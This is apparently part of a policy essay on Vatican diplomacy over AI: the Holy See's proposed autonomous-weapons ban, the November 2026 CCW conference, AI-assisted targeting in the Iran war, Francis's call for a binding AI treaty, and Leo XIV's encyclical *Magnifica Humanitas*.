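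The Holy See set out its proposed ban in a paper for the November conference. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See wanted a moratorium during negotiations, then a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibition would cover weapons that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

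The second category is very broad. The laws of war tolerate some accidental deaths if they are not excessive, so the Holy See would hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than bombs or artillery. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea might be allowed, but one that attacks vehicles in a town would not. The Holy See also warned that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid escalation. This warning is a useful addition to the 2023 argument because governments can take it seriously without sharing any Catholic view of moral judgment.

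### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW has 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, each binding only on the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. When they met for their Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, a large majority of governments wanted negotiations.

Two counts show the majority. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous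 weapons* gave a lower count, which covered only support for a binding instrument. The Assembly vote was also open to countries outside the CCW.

The United States argued for a non-binding document. It said that states could revise one easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also held that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. The parties' decision fell between these positions:

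| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal of the seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal before the conference | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

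Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft was weakened. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still required experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer specified that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and was describing a closed meeting, and the final document does not name the states that objected. However, a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

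The experts have two years to draft an instrument on how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems. In 2028 they are to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

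The Swiss have a point, because the previous mandate, from 2023, only asked the experts to collect "elements" for such an instrument. But the experts must agree by consensus, so any state that rejects binding rules now can reject them again in 2028. The Holy See had supported a treaty by 2026, which is now out of reach.

The parties endorsed the elements that the experts had collected. According to 日本時事新聞, states should keep LAWS under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and be able to stop them where feasible. The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Governments thus agree, at least in general terms, with Francis's unspoken premise and most of what he asked for in 2023, but they are divided over the ban he asked for in 2024. The ICRC and the Holy See both want to prohibit weapons that target people, but the experts could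 not agree on any such prohibition.

Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as Løvold recommends. No single state could then block the text, but the treaty would not bind the military powers that stayed out. 日本時事新聞 objects that Japan would be accepting limits that did not cover its neighbours' weapons. When states agree, the CCW can restrict a weapon before anyone has used it, as its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers did. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol.

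### "Meaningful" oversight in the Iran war

Under the elements endorsed in Geneva, a weapon is not a LAWS if the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve would therefore normally fall outside the new instrument, but Francis's sentence covers it because he asks for oversight of "weapon systems" in general.

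The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a hard test for that sentence. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which works out to about one target every 86 seconds.

Individual decisions may have taken longer than 86 seconds, because planners may have chosen and checked many of the targets before the war, and many officers can work at once. If 100 reviewers had divided 1,000 targets evenly and worked for all 24 hours, each reviewer could have spent 2.4 hours on each target. The 86-second figure also does not show how much of the selection Maven did. To judge whether oversight was meaningful, one would need to know how long reviewers took, what information they had, and how often they rejected a target.

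One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

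If a person did approve the strike, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. More time might not have helped either, because a careful reviewer with outdated information about the site can still approve the wrong building. Leo's word "informed" addresses this failure more directly than any of Francis's three adjectives. If officers ignored warnings, oversight failed because people disregarded information that was available. Francis's argument also requires someone to answer for the deaths, but by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

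## The call for a binding AI treaty and how governments responded

In part 8 of the message, Francis turns from weapons to AI in general. He sets out five things that he wants from governments:

- Each state should regulate AI within its own borders.
- International organisations should help states reach agreements, and coordinate how states apply and enforce them.
- All nations should together adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms".
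- Regulation should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.
- The debate should include everyone with a stake in it, including "the poor, the powerless" and others who often go unheard.

Francis does not say which uses of AI the treaty should prohibit, how anyone would check that states obeyed it, which body would enforce it, or when states should finish it. He also does not say whether it would bind armed forces, though the phrase "in its many forms" suggests that it would. A foreign ministry that agreed with all of part 8 would still have had to decide what to propose. The Holy See's diplomats were much more specific about autonomous weapons, for which they wanted a moratorium, a prohibition and eventually a deadline.

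The footnotes on either side of the request for a treaty show the kind of international order Francis had in mind. One cites six paragraphs of *Fratelli Tutti*. There he argues that economic and financial power crosses borders and has weakened nation states, so the world needs stronger international institutions that can impose sanctions. He wants a reformed United Nations with "real teeth" and prefers multilateral agreements to bilateral ones because they protect weaker states better. The message's proposal is much milder, since international organisations would only coordinate enforcement.

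The other footnote cites a paragraph of his environmental encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, about what states owe their citizens at home. It says that political institutions exist to prevent bad practice and also to promote best practice, stimulate creativity and encourage "individual or group initiatives". Francis repeats this nearly word for word in the message. He therefore models AI regulation on environmental law, in which governments set limits and also support better methods.

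### The proposed international AI organisation

The Holy See had already proposed a permanent international body for AI. Zengarini reports that Monsignor John Putzer suggested it in a speech in Geneva in December 2021, in which he also called for supervision of weapons. The organisation would ensure the right of all states to take part in the "fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses".

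This wording closely follows Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. In return, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check. The Holy See's proposal includes a similar exchange but no inspections. The organisation would spread the benefits of AI, which matters to poorer countries, but as described it could not enforce a treaty.

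Gallagher (2023), in *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity*, supported the idea of a new AI organisation before the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2023. He kept the exchange of information and added "integral human development", the Catholic standard of progress, meaning the good of every person and of the whole person, but left out the right of all states to take part. Earlier in the speech he had said that UN reform should start by making existing bodies more efficient rather than by multiplying "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions". A new AI organisation fits awkwardly with that advice, and he did not explain why AI deserved an exception.

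Francis does not mention the organisation in the message. He may have thought a treaty should come first, or wanted to leave the institutional details to governments.

An advisory group that the UN Secretary-General appointed in October 2023 also considered an international AI agency. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend one at that stage, but the group thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. The Holy See has a similar aim, but a body founded by China would struggle to win the trust of the United States, the other leading AI power.

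### How governments received the request

On 8 January 2024, a week after the World Day of Peace, Francis gave his yearly address to the ambassadors accredited to the Holy See. In a passage on education, he told them why he had devoted the message to AI and insisted that no algorithm or machine could take the place of the human person. He wanted careful attention to AI nationally and internationally, but he did not campaign for the treaty in the address.

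No government appears to have responded by drafting a treaty, offering to host negotiations or proposing a UN resolution to begin them. Because the Holy See is only an observer at the General Assembly, another state would have had to introduce a resolution there. Italy came closest to a public response when it invited Francis to address the G7 leaders on AI in June 2024, though the invitation did not commit any of their governments to a treaty.

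Newsday reports that the Holy See's remarks on AI, delivered by Gallagher in September 2023, were among the most extensive that any delegation made from the Assembly's rostrum, although Britain devoted most of its speech to the subject.

A more general explanation for the silence comes from realist thinkers, who, according to Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, believe religious actors have no role in international relations. Realists hold that states act on power and interest, and the Holy See has neither an army nor an AI industry to bargain with. This explains why it could not force the issue. It can still have influence by bringing together people who would not otherwise meet, though those people cannot ratify a treaty. The association mentions the Minerva Dialogues with AI industry leaders and a July 2025 meeting in Rome where Nobel laureates and Catholic experts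 discussed AI and nuclear weapons.

### What governments agreed instead

When Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI, the Holy See was already helping to negotiate one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, had begun work on its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in 2022. Eleven non-member states took part, including the Holy See, the United States, Japan and Israel, but not China. Francis does not mention these talks in the message, and the message cannot have caused them, because they began almost two years before he published it.

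The Council opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Holy See was not among them. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

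The convention deals best with the cases in part 5 of the message. If a government uses an AI system to decide claims for benefits or asylum, and the system can significantly affect human rights, the government must give the people affected enough information to contest the decision and an effective way to complain. This would help someone the system wrongly refused, though it would not guarantee the mercy Francis also wanted.

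The negotiators left large gaps elsewhere:

- **Companies.** A state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting for them. It must also address the risks from other firms, but it can choose its own measures.
- **Research.** The convention does not cover systems still in development unless their testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
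- **Security and defence.** States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside it altogether.
- **Prohibited uses.** Each state must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but the convention bans none itself.

States report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, and each must have its own oversight body. The conference cannot fine or otherwise punish a state.

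In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, United Nations member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence without telling governments what to do. Governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules, and their work excludes military AI.

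| | Francis's request | Council of Europe convention | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding on states that ratify | None |
| Reach | All nations | Council members, negotiating states, the EU and others by invitation | All UN members |
| Development of AI | Covered | Mostly outside | Study and discussion |
| Military AI | Apparently covered | Outside | Outside |
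| Enforcement | By states, with international coordination | By states, which report to one another | None |

Only the convention is binding, but unlike the UN bodies, it is not global. Both leave out war, the subject that links Francis's treaty most directly to peace. Governments discuss military AI separately. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026), they were to meet at the UN in June 2026 to consider its "opportunities and challenges" for the first time.

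The message probably did not lead to the UN bodies either. The advisory group that recommended them began work in October 2023, before Francis published the message. Paolo Benanti, a member of the group and the friar who coined "algor-ethics", could have brought Vatican ideas into it directly, but he was one of about forty people, and nothing in the public record attributes the recommendations to him.

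The Holy See has since supported the new bodies. As the panel prepared to present its work, a Vatican diplomat asked for a "rigorous assessment" of AI (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for 'rigorous assessment' of AI*). Another told the Global Dialogue of "the necessity for robust governance" (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for 'robust governance' of AI*). In September 2026, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, addressed a UN meeting on AI and human development (Catholic Culture, *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*). He also called for limits on AI at the General Assembly that month (Orendain, 2026, *Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI*).

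### The case against a single broad treaty

Francis's own message supplies an argument against covering all AI in one treaty. In part 2, he writes that AI has no single definition and is "a galaxy of different realities", and that a system's impact depends on where people use it. If so, a program that ranks job applicants and one that guides a missile have little in common that a treaty could regulate, and rules broad enough to cover both might be too vague to require anything specific.

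The usual answer to this problem is a framework treaty, in which states first agree on principles and a forum, then add protocols on particular uses. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works this way, but its recent history shows that states can join the framework and then block the most important protocol.

Narrower treaties attract support more easily. By May 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 130 states that had expressed support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. No comparable group has backed a general AI treaty. Governments are unlikely to agree on one soon, since they have not yet agreed on how to regulate autonomous weapons, which most of them already want to do.

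Enforcement is even harder, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres explained in a 2023 speech to the Security Council, quoted in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*. He said that powerful AI models were already widely available, that people could move AI tools around the world with very little trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He still thought the need for global standards made the UN "the ideal place" to develop them.

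His second point applies more to finished software than to its development. Companies train the most powerful models in very large data centres, which inspectors could find. At the press conference for the message, Barbara Caputo complained that few universities could afford such computers. That scarcity would leave inspectors with fewer sites to watch. A treaty on training the largest models would therefore be easier to check than one on every use of AI. But it would miss most of the injustices in part 5, since a bank can refuse loans unfairly with a small program on an ordinary computer.

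The United States raises a different objection. Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare* describes the Trump administration as pushing for faster innovation in AI and defence amid competition with China. A government in that position fears obeying limits that its rival ignores. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The United States had also opposed the appointment of the UN panel's members, which the General Assembly approved in February by 117 votes to 2.

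Whether a treaty could overcome this rivalry depends on what the two governments want. If each would accept limits as long as the other did, the obstacle is mistrust, which inspections could remove. If each would prefer to race ahead even while the other held back, the treaty would need penalties for cheating as well as inspections. Francis proposes neither, so part 8 offers little answer to the strongest objection to a treaty.

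Francis has a better answer to critics who argue that regulation delays useful products and favors large companies, which can afford lawyers more easily than small ones. Heavy rules could increase the concentration of wealth that he fears. He hopes for AI that improves agriculture and education, and he thinks good regulation should encourage new approaches. A treaty could do so by placing its heaviest duties on the largest developers. It could also give companies similar rules in every country and stop them from moving to wherever the law is weakest. Stopping such moves is the best practical reason for a global treaty, but it would work only if the countries with the largest AI companies joined.

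### What Leo XIV kept and changed

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later. Crux describes it as the first papal document of such significance to address the subject.

Like Francis, Leo believes that states cannot govern AI alone. He invites everyone to imagine "more effective international institutions" that protect the global common good while respecting differences between nations. He also wants states and transnational institutions to ensure fair rules, so that schools, local communities and associations have a voice in decisions about jobs, services and data. Francis similarly asked governments to listen to the poor and powerless. But Leo does not ask for a binding treaty in his discussion of these principles. He mentions Francis three times there, in connection with property, solidarity and social exclusion, not AI.

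Leo's most important change is to use the principle of subsidiarity to restrain technology companies. This Catholic principle holds that a higher authority should not take over what families, communities and other smaller groups can do for themselves, and Catholics have often used it to restrain the state. Leo argues that in the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but the large technology companies, which set the conditions of everyday life. He calls on governments to help restrain them.

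Leo is also more specific than Francis about what this requires: independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress. He counts algorithms, data and digital platforms among the goods intended for everyone, which limits what their owners may rightly do with them. A legislature could turn his list into law more easily than Francis's general request, but Leo does not say who would carry out the checks or what would happen to a company that failed them.

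Leo wants responsibility for the use of AI in war to be clear at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a decision. This answers a question that Francis left open, because a designer could not pass all the blame to a commander. Human Rights Watch also quotes Leo's demand that military AI face "the most rigorous ethical constraints".

At the presentation on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed", a word he chose deliberately. He had heard troubling accounts of weapons almost beyond human control and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare, work and security. In the encyclical, as Crux quotes it, disarming AI means freeing it from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he considers economic and cognitive as well as military. He also rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the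 right to govern".

This directly answers the argument from rivalry with China. Leo thinks the race itself is the problem, so fear of losing it cannot justify refusing rules. His moral criticism has force, but a government that expects its rival to keep racing still needs a reason to stop first. His wider meaning of "disarm" also makes the demand harder to write into a treaty, because inspectors cannot measure competitive attitudes the way they can count missiles.

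Leo compares AI with nuclear energy, saying that both must serve everyone. The comparison fits the Holy See's proposal for an organisation, which borrows wording from the nuclear treaty, but the comparison also has the difficulties that Guterres described.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical's defence of multilateralism. In *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, he argued that the world needed a voice to fill a "leadership vacuum". His support shows that the argument can appeal to an international lawyer, but he no longer represents a government.

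The Vatican has also started to build institutions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week* that a symposium called AI4Peace opened in Rome on 21 September with a message from Leo and was to close by founding an association. Leo was due at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, later that week. An association can keep attention on the subject between papal speeches, which the Holy See's proposal for an intergovernmental organisation has not yet done.

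AI will be the subject of the World Day of Peace again on 1 January 2027. The Vatican announced in August 2026 that Leo had chosen the theme "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace: Politics as Preventive Responsibility". The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development said he wanted to highlight the moral responsibility of politicians. Francis had addressed developers, teachers and believers as well as politicians, so the new theme places more of the responsibility on lawmakers.

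According to ICN's *60th World Day of Peace theme*, Pope Leo calls for "shared agreements" that protect human responsibility and humanitarian principles where lives and peaceful coexistence are at stake. Several agreements on the most serious uses of AI would be easier to negotiate than a single treaty covering all of AI. They would also leave the use of AI in assessing mortgage and job applications to national law.
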